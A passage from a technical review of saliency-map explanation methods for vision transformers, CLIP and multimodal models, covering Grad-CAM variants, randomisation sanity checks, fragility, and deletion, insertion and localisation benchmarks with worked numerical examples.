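Grad-CAM also averages the gradients over patch tokens. This is harmless in a convolutional network with global average pooling, but the last attention layer of a transformer weights each patch by its attention, so the gradients differ with the attention weights. Suppose two patches have a value of 4 in one channel, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and gradients of 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 7.2 and 0.8. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by the average gradient of 1, which gives 4 for both patches.

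Grad-CAM's low scores on attention maps in the tests by Chefer and Achtibat fit this account, but a recent medical study doesn't. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanations of a breast MRI classifier built on DINOv3, a vision transformer. They removed patches in order of importance by blocking attention to them, and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, where lower is better. Grad-CAM on patch tokens and gradient-weighted rollout both scored 0.336. HiResCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each patch, scored 0.417, and a random order scored 0.512.

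One possible reason is that the gradients at individual patches were noisy and averaging them removed more noise than information. The study shows that keeping every gradient separate is not always better, but it covered 116 test cases and a classifier with 57% accuracy, so the result may not hold for other networks.

### CLIP and similarity to a prompt

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. One encoder turns the image into a vector $F_I$, another turns a text prompt into a vector $F_T$, and the output is their cosine similarity:

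$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I \rVert\, \lVert F_T \rVert}$$

A heatmap for CLIP explains the similarity between the image and text vectors, with the prompt taking the place of the class. Changing "dog" to "frisbee" in the prompt changes the text vector and therefore the gradients.

CLIP's training uses only the CLS token from the last layer, so nothing requires that layer's patch tokens to match the text. When each patch token is compared directly with the text vector, background patches often match the prompt better than the object does. Some methods alter CLIP or use intermediate values to get better matches. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Grad-ECLIP* that a patch can resemble the prompt even if the network didn't use it for the similarity score.

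Grad-ECLIP works with the attention layer that feeds the CLS token. If $o$ is that layer's output for the CLS token and $v_{ik}$ is channel $k$ of patch $i$'s value vector, the heatmap at patch $i$ is based on

$$H_i = \lambda_i \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_k}\, v_{ik}$$

The gradient measures how important each channel is for this image and prompt. It comes from the single CLS output, so it doesn't need to be averaged over patches. The factor $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the CLS token attends to patch $i$.

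If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, the values would add up to a first-order estimate of the layer's effect on the similarity. Zhao and colleagues use a looser measure of attention because CLIP's softmax weights are close to zero for most patches. For example, softmax turns scores of 8 and 4 into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so the second patch barely shows in the heatmap. The looser measure shows more of the object, but the values no longer add up to an estimate of the layer's effect.

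The same calculation on the text encoder gives a weight for each word. For the prompt "A dog is playing with frisbee", the most important words were "dog" and "frisbee", and the image heatmap highlighted both objects.

Relevance propagation also works for CLIP, but cosine similarity causes the same problem as LayerNorm. Doubling the image vector doesn't change the similarity, so the relevance would sum to zero. Nishankar and colleagues prevent this by treating the vector lengths in the denominator as constants.

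### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model converts an image into visual tokens and then writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary and can have its own heatmap, so an answer of 20 tokens can have 20 heatmaps.

#### One map per word

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start with a version of CAM. Let $F$ be the matrix of final visual token vectors and $w_t$ the output layer's weights for the word $t$. The map is

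$$A_t = (F w_t)^+$$

These maps overlap for related words. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also lit up the plate. Across random pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps. Li and colleagues describe this as interference from earlier words and subtract it:

$$\hat{A}_t = (A_t - s\,E_t)^+$$

$E_t$ is a weighted average of the maps for the prompt and the earlier words of the answer, with higher weights for words more closely related to $t$. The factor $s$ minimizes the sum of squared differences between $sE_t$ and $A_t$.

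For example, suppose the map for "fork" is 4 on the fork, 5 on the plate and 1 on the table, and the average of the earlier maps is 1, 5 and 1. The best value of $s$ is 30/27 = 1.11. Subtracting 1.11 times the average leaves 2.89 on the fork and slightly negative values elsewhere, which are set to zero. A filter then removes isolated bright spots by sorting the values in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and averaging them, with the most weight on those near the median.

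For Qwen2-VL-2B, Li and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods of at least 8.96% on COCO captions and 8.54% on OpenPSG. On COCO, the gains for seven models ranged from 5.45% to 11.0%. The score combines how well the map overlaps the object for nouns with how little it highlights for words such as "the" and "is", so it measures whether the maps look right to people. Li and colleagues chose it because covering part of the image can change the whole answer, which makes deletion tests difficult.

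The paper calls the subtraction causal inference, but the method doesn't change the input or the earlier words. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it saw a plate, subtracting the plate would remove real evidence.

The word "interference" may also be misleading. In most of these models, the image comes before the text and tokens can't receive information from later ones, so the visual token vectors are fixed before the answer begins. The original map for "fork" would therefore be the same if "plate" had never appeared. The overlap more likely arises because the visual tokens on the plate resemble both words. The final visual tokens also don't feed into the next word, just as the final patch tokens of a vision transformer don't feed into its classifier. The map shows where the model's representation of the image resembles a word, which is weaker evidence than a map of what led the model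 to write that word.

#### Visual attention sinks

Attention from a generated word to the visual tokens gives another map, but some patches are bright whatever the word is. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that visual tokens that received high attention but had nothing to do with the word had extremely large values in a few particular dimensions of their vectors, unlike relevant visual tokens.

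The same dimensions are large in the token that marks the beginning of a text, which researchers call an attention sink because language models give it a lot of attention regardless of its content. The bright but irrelevant patches thus seem to be visual attention sinks, which depend on properties of the tokens and not on the word. They resemble the high-norm tokens in vision transformers.

If a bright patch in an attention map has very large values in these dimensions, its brightness is poor evidence that the model used that part of the image for the word. Brightness is also poor evidence when the patch is bright for every word in the answer, including "the".

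#### When the model returns only text

Gradients, attention weights and relevance require access to the model's internal values, which many commercial models don't provide. The alternative is to cover parts of the image and run the model again. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the probability of the first word of the answer.

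A simple search adds one region at a time, always choosing the region that raises the probability most. With 64 regions, a complete ranking takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs. The new method, TRACE, looks for a small set of regions instead. It tries random sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely to be chosen in the next round. This can find regions that matter only in combination.

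Gu and colleagues applied TRACE to wrong answers about whether an object was in the image. Changing the image with a single mask corrected 94.44% of these answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The regions clearly affected the answers, but the high success rates are less surprising because the search selects masks by their effect on the model and a yes-or-no question has only one other answer.

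If even the probabilities are unavailable, they can be estimated by asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling on. With 20 repetitions, an answer with a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. Testing 64 regions would take 1,280 requests, and differences below about 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Fewer, larger regions require fewer requests but give a coarser map. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the effect of a region is visible only when the answer changes, so a considerable drop in probability can go undetected.

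The question should allow only a short answer, such as "yes" or "no", because covering a region can change the wording of a longer answer. A user can also ask the model to name or draw a box around the part of the image it relied on. This reply is also generated, so the user should test it the same way, by covering that area and checking whether the original answer changes.

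## Tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned

If a heatmap shows what a network learned, it should look different for a network that learned something else. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random values, and the label test trains a second network on shuffled labels.

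### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues first computed heatmaps for trained networks. They then gave random weights to the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computed the maps again. They continued downward until every layer was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They randomised the largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps.

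They compared the maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. They calculated it for both signed and absolute pixel values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. The result for Grad-CAM depends somewhat on the similarity measure, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were about as high as those of the two guided methods.

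Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps. The rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but with signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image leaves its pattern in the map whatever the gradient is. Four pixels are enough to show this for gradient times input:

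| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Random gradient | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The absolute products have the same order in both networks, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is only 0.2.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the weight test on integrated gradients with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM was about half as high. In the language model BERT, the maps changed with or without the multiplication. A word's importance in BERT is a sum over many internal values, and positive and negative terms cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains.

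### Training on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two datasets, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its labels and can only guess on new images. The researchers then compared its maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

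The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could mistake them for sensible explanations. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. This shape is strongly preserved for digits because the background pixels are zero, so multiplying by the input gives zero there for every network.

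A network that memorises random labels must still distinguish the training images, and it can only use the strokes of the digits to do so. A map that covers the digit is therefore not necessarily wrong for that network. The label test is more convincing when a method gives the same strokes the same values in the network trained on random labels and the one trained on true labels.

### Comparison with an edge detector

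An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. In a photograph with one clear object, many edges lie on that object, so a viewer can easily mistake its outline for evidence of what the network learned.

Even the plain gradient can pick out edges in a simple untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern changes.

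Take a filter with the arbitrary weights (−3, 1, 1) and a row of eight pixels:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The filter gives a positive sum only at the two positions where it straddles the edge, so all the nonzero gradients are there. The saliency map therefore marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

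### Objections about the task and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. Their maps would then be similar even if the method described each network correctly. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

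Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, some of the digit images contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In another task, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

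Guided backpropagation therefore does more than detect edges, since the baboon has edges too. But the evidence is a set of example maps, with no measurements, and it compares different networks rather than different classes in one network. It doesn't address the finding by Nie and colleagues that the method's maps barely change from one class to another.

Test results also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three object detectors. They scored the maps by eye for signs of dependence on the weights. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the integrated gradients versions scored 5 and the guided backpropagation versions scored 1.

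Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the test outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. That may be too strong, because they judged only 15 images, and guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs.

### How much of the network survives randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising a network's upper layers leaves its trained lower layers intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a correct map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. When the researchers randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, maps from relevance propagation still marked a fish's outline and a golf flagstick, while the lake and the grass stayed dark.

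Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron uses random weights to combine two groups of activations, equal in number, with one group ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. So parts of the image that strongly activate the last trained layer will usually dominate the map, even though the class scores have changed completely.

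When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because skip connections carried much of the signal past that layer. A faithful heatmap should barely change in such a case.

This is a good objection to measuring how quickly a map changes as the randomisation moves down the network. It is weaker once every layer is random, because no trained features are left. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation still produced similar maps at that point, which fits the account by Nie and colleagues that the method partly reconstructs the image.

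### Why noisy maps score well

Binder and colleagues also object to the way the test compares maps. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two matching patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.04 and $C = 0.0009$, a covariance of 0.02 makes this factor 0.51. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes it 0.01. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore do extremely well, although its maps would contain no information.

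The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, and part of its success in the weight test may come from that noise. Binder and colleagues compared the weight test with one that blurs the highest-ranked regions of an image and records how far the prediction falls. In the blurring test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that replacing regions of an image has problems too, so the disagreement doesn't show which ranking is right.

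They accept that a map should depend on the network's weights, but they advise randomising the weights only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The revised tests of 2024

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes much of the noise that lowers SSIM. With this version, gradient methods scored worse, while the score of guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

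The efficient version doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has been randomised:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less certain, so its explanation should be more disordered.

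Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this score. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Maps of random numbers scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below the random maps.

The entropy score can't detect a change in where a map's values fall, because its bins ignore location. If randomising the weights moved a bright patch from a cat to the wall behind it without changing any values, the score would be zero. A map that is already noisy also has little room to become more disordered, which may be why the gradient methods did worse on this score.

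Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of all three tests by disturbing images and networks slightly or severely and checking whether the results responded appropriately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. The explanations from every method they examined changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed the simple yes-or-no check.

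Researchers still use the original procedure with other measures. Because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and reports rank correlation and the similarity of local edge directions. Dropping SSIM doesn't remove the advantage of noisy maps, since two maps of unrelated noise also have a rank correlation near zero.

### Results for vision transformers

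Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten layers, chosen at random, in two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. They measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so 0 means no change and 1 means no remaining correlation. Grad-CAM changed least, scoring 0.69 on ViT-B/16 and 0.57 on ViT-L/16. The other methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, scored between 0.79 and 0.93.

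Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of the input image, and Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed for either transformer. This may be because they took the tokens from after the last attention layer, where the patch gradients can all be zero.

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised all the weights of a small vision transformer that has no CLS token and is designed for medical images. The table compares the maps for 28 images before and after randomisation. If the two maps for an image ranked the patches in unrelated ways, their top tenths would overlap by about 0.10.

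| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

The rank correlation shows that the order of the patches in gradient-weighted rollout changed, although cosine similarity alone makes the method seem to ignore the weights completely. The two measures can differ greatly when maps are nearly uniform. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 and a rank correlation of −1. They would look like opposites after the usual rescaling of colours, so the rank correlation is closer to what a viewer sees.

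Attention rollout thus depends on the trained weights, although its ranking changed slightly less than those of the other methods. But it does not use the final classification layer, so randomising only that layer would scramble the predictions without changing the map.

Researchers who introduce a new transformer method often run the weight test on it. Jeanneret and colleagues found low similarity between the maps of their redesigned network HiT before and after its weights were randomized, and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows its maps breaking up as the layers of a DeiT model are randomized. Even noise passes this test, so passing is a minimum requirement and only weak evidence in a method's favor.

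### What a failure or a pass shows

A failure in the weight test counts against a method only if three conditions hold. The randomised network must behave differently from the trained one, the comparison must keep positive and negative signs where they carry meaning, and the trained network must rely on something in the image that a random network would not single out. The failure of guided backpropagation on a fully random Inception v3 meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful for photographs of a single object, so better evidence against the method is that its heatmaps change little when a different class is chosen.

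Passing the two tests shows much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method could use the network's weights as the seed of a random number generator. It would give a new map for every network and pass both tests, but its maps would explain nothing.

In 2018, Grad-CAM passed a test that compares heatmaps from trained and random networks. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights animals in a part of the image that cannot affect the output. Averaging the gradients causes this error in both kinds of network, so the test can't detect it.

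### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Conversely, a heatmap can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by altering images too slightly for a person to notice.

A small change to an image can alter its gradient map without changing the prediction, because the prediction depends on the score, while the map depends on the score's slope. Suppose the score is the larger of $3a + b$ and $a + 3b$, for two pixels $a$ and $b$. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 2.03 and the gradient is (3, 1). At (0.50, 0.51) the score is the same, but the gradient is (1, 3), so the brighter pixel in the map switches from $a$ to $b$.

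A person would call the two images the same picture. Each map is correct for its own image but is a poor explanation of anything the images have in common. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, citing Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), link this fragility to the abrupt changes of slope in ReLU networks. They report that replacing ReLUs with smoother functions makes the maps more robust.

#### Adding a constant to the input

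In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant shift to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. The adjusted network gives the same output for each shifted image as the original did for the unshifted one, so they argue that the two networks' heatmaps should match too.

For the score $S = 2a + b$ at the pixel values (0.1, 0.8), gradient times input gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.8. Adding 1 to both pixels and subtracting 3 in the formula to compensate keeps the score at 1 and the gradient at (2, 1). But the contributions become 2.2 and 1.8, so the first pixel now contributes more than the second. If the shift contains a pattern, that pattern can appear in the map. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that experiments by Kindermans and colleagues on handwritten digits forced explanations to change in this way.

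The shift does not affect the plain gradient. It affects integrated gradients if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline shifts with the images. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) returns the contributions to 0.2 and 0.8. The test therefore mostly reveals an unstated choice of baseline.

#### Training a network to give misleading maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the network instead of the image. They fine-tuned trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps, such as ones that highlight the wrong part of the image. The networks lost little accuracy, and the misleading maps also appeared on images outside the training set.

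Neither randomisation test would detect this. The misleading pattern is stored in the weights, so it disappears when the weights are randomised, and the method passes. If someone else trained the network and had a reason to influence its heatmap, the heatmap is therefore weak evidence of what the network relies on.

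## Measuring heatmaps by deleting pixels and by comparing with marked objects

Randomising a network can expose a method that ignores what the network learned, but it doesn't show whether a heatmap marks the right pixels. To check that, researchers either remove the highlighted pixels and run the network again, which tests faithfulness, or compare the highlighted area with an object that people have marked, which tests localisation.

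### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels from an image in the order of their heatmap values, highest first. After each step, the network classifies what is left, and the tester records the probability of the explained class. The deletion score is the area under this curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c(x_{-f})\, df$$

Here $x_{-f}$ is the image after deleting the fraction $f$ of its pixels that the map ranks highest. If the network depends on those pixels, the probability falls early and the area is small, so lower scores are better.

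Suppose a network gives a photograph a cat probability of 0.9, and the tester removes a third of the pixels at a time, following two different maps:

| Share removed | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.608 |

For map A, the average probabilities over the three steps are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.075, and their mean is 0.325. Map A is better because deleting the third of the pixels it ranks highest removes most of the network's confidence.

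An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly, so higher scores are better. Poolpol and colleagues credit Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) with popularizing both tests.

The deletion and insertion tests can disagree when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose an image has four equal parts, two that each show a cat and two that show background. The model's probability for "cat" is 1 if at least one cat is visible and 0 otherwise. One map ranks the two cats first, and another ranks one cat first and the other last. Both maps get an insertion score of 0.875, because the first cat is enough to restore the probability. The first map's deletion score is 0.375 and the second's is 0.875, because the probability falls only after both cats are deleted.

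The area also depends on the network. If a second network is half as confident at every step, its deletion score is half as large, although its heatmap is no better. Comparing scores from different networks is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports each network's score for removing pixels in random order.

### Images with holes

The main objection to these tests is that an image with holes is unlike the images the network was trained on. The probability may fall because the image has lost evidence for the class, or because the holes themselves are unfamiliar.

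Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the method of removing patches matters for their breast MRI classifier, which distinguishes scans with no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the same image. The black and white values were ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of any test scan. A fourth method left the pixels unchanged and blocked the transformer's attention to the patch. The table gives deletion scores.

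| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in image | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored within about 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. All the scores were close to one third, as expected from a three-class network with no information. A few black patches were probably enough to eliminate the network's confidence, wherever they were placed.

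Blocking attention separated the methods much better, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled option. But it works only for transformers, and a network that always received every patch in training has not learned to work with fewer.

The ranking of the two best methods also depended on the test. Grad-CAM had the higher insertion score (0.637 against 0.621), while gradient-weighted rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the study doesn't show that either method is better.

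### Retraining with ROAR and filling with ROAD

Hooker and colleagues responded to the objection with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure how far its test accuracy falls below that of the original network.

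The new network was trained on images with holes, so a fall in accuracy can't be explained by the holes being unfamiliar. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking in this test.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Testing ten methods at five levels of removal means training 50 networks, even without repeats. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose a network recognises cats by their ears alone, and a faithful map marks the ears. A new network trained on images with the ears removed can learn to recognise cats by their tails, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

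If a map outlines bicycles precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bicycle-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognize the class from its shape. A map with accurate outlines may then score worse than a vague one.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", hides the holes instead of retraining the model. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In a row with the values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the hole has no visible border.

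This takes far less computation, but the filling can put back the evidence the tester meant to remove. If the missing pixels are in the middle of a blue bird, the filled area will be blue too, because the neighbouring pixels are blue. The probability then stays high, even though the network may depend on that colour. Large filled areas also look unnaturally smooth, so the objection about unfamiliar images still applies, though less strongly.

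### The pointing game and overlap scores

Localisation tests need images in which people have marked the object with a box or an outline. The pointing game considers only the location of a map's highest value. The map scores a hit if that location is inside the marked area, and the final score is the share of images with a hit.

Intersection over union uses more of the map. The tester chooses a threshold, treats every location above it as highlighted, and compares the highlighted area $H$ with the marked area $G$:

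$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap G|}{|H \cup G|}$$

If the map highlights 100 cells, the object covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60 / 120 = 0.5. The threshold for highlighting can greatly affect the score. If a tester treats half of the image as highlighted, an object that covers 5% of the image cannot score above 0.1.

The energy-based pointing game divides the sum of the map's values inside the marked area by the sum over the whole image, and needs no threshold.

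Each score has its own chance level. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The box around the object covered 59% of the image on average, so a randomly chosen point hit it about 60% of the time. The object's exact outline covered 18% on average, so a map of random values would score 0.18 in the energy-based version.

#### Why localisation tests the network and the map together

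*ReViT-RF*, which classifies lung tumours on CT scans, uses the pointing game and intersection over union to check that its Grad-CAM maps focus on the nodules instead of irrelevant structures. High scores are reassuring about the whole system, but low scores can mean either that the network relied on something other than the nodule or that it relied on the nodule and the map failed to show this.

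Comparison with marked objects gives a low score to a faithful map of a network that relies on the background, such as Birchfield's white-square network. A method that always outlined the most prominent object would score well for that network and hide its reliance on the background.

Localisation scores therefore measure faithfulness only if there is separate evidence that the network uses the marked object. They are more directly useful when someone wants to find objects with a classifier and doesn't need to know how it classified the image.

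### An audit of industrial inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested heatmaps on diagrams of silicon wafers that show which chips are faulty. The dataset has 172,950 labelled diagrams in nine classes, such as a ring of faulty chips at the edge or a cluster in the centre. They trained four kinds of network three times each and ran deletion tests on 594 images for each kind of network, replacing the removed pixels with zero. Zero means empty background in these diagrams, so it is a more natural replacement than in a photograph.

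On a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, the methods gave very different deletion scores:

| Order of removal | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Random | 0.480 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Attention rollout | 0.211 |

Grad-CAM was no better than random on this network and little better on the two convolutional networks. On DenseNet-121 it scored 0.544, against 0.508 for a random order. On a version of ResNet-18, the maps had almost the same blob in the upper left for every class.

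ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four networks, which might have made its decisions easier to disrupt. To check this, Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, and rollout on ViT-Tiny still did best. Deleting pixels in random order also gave similar scores on all four networks, between 0.475 and 0.508, so rollout's lead on ViT-Tiny doesn't come from that network being more sensitive to missing pixels in general.

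However, the result depended on what replaced the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, ViT-Tiny with rollout fell from first place to third. They suggest that a blurred cluster of faulty chips is still recognisable, so the test penalises a map that marks such a cluster precisely.

The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products and materials such as metal nuts and leather. Here the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to separate good items from defective ones. The table compares single training runs. Lower deletion scores and higher overlap with the marked defects are better.

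| Network and method | Wafers, zero filling | Wafers, blurred | Products, deletion | Products, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.133 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.141 |

On the product photographs, rollout was worst at deletion but best at overlap. Jia and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention covered the defects without ranking the pixels by their importance to the decision. Another possible cause of the poor deletion score is that a blank patch on a metal nut may look like a defect, which could keep the probability of "defective" high however accurate the map is.

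Jia and colleagues also tested RISE, which needs no access to the network's internal values. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On the wafers, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks, far better than the other methods, partly because it builds its maps by removing pixels, much as the test does. But on the product photographs it scored between 0.656 and 0.938, and beat the other method only on ViT-Tiny.

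### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues compared thirteen methods under identical conditions on eight ImageNet networks, from the convolutional ResNet-50 to several kinds of transformer. The table shows two of the methods. VarGrad resembles SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their average. EfficientViT-B2 replaces ordinary attention with a linear version that needs less computation.

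| Method and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pointing game | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| VarGrad, pointing game | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
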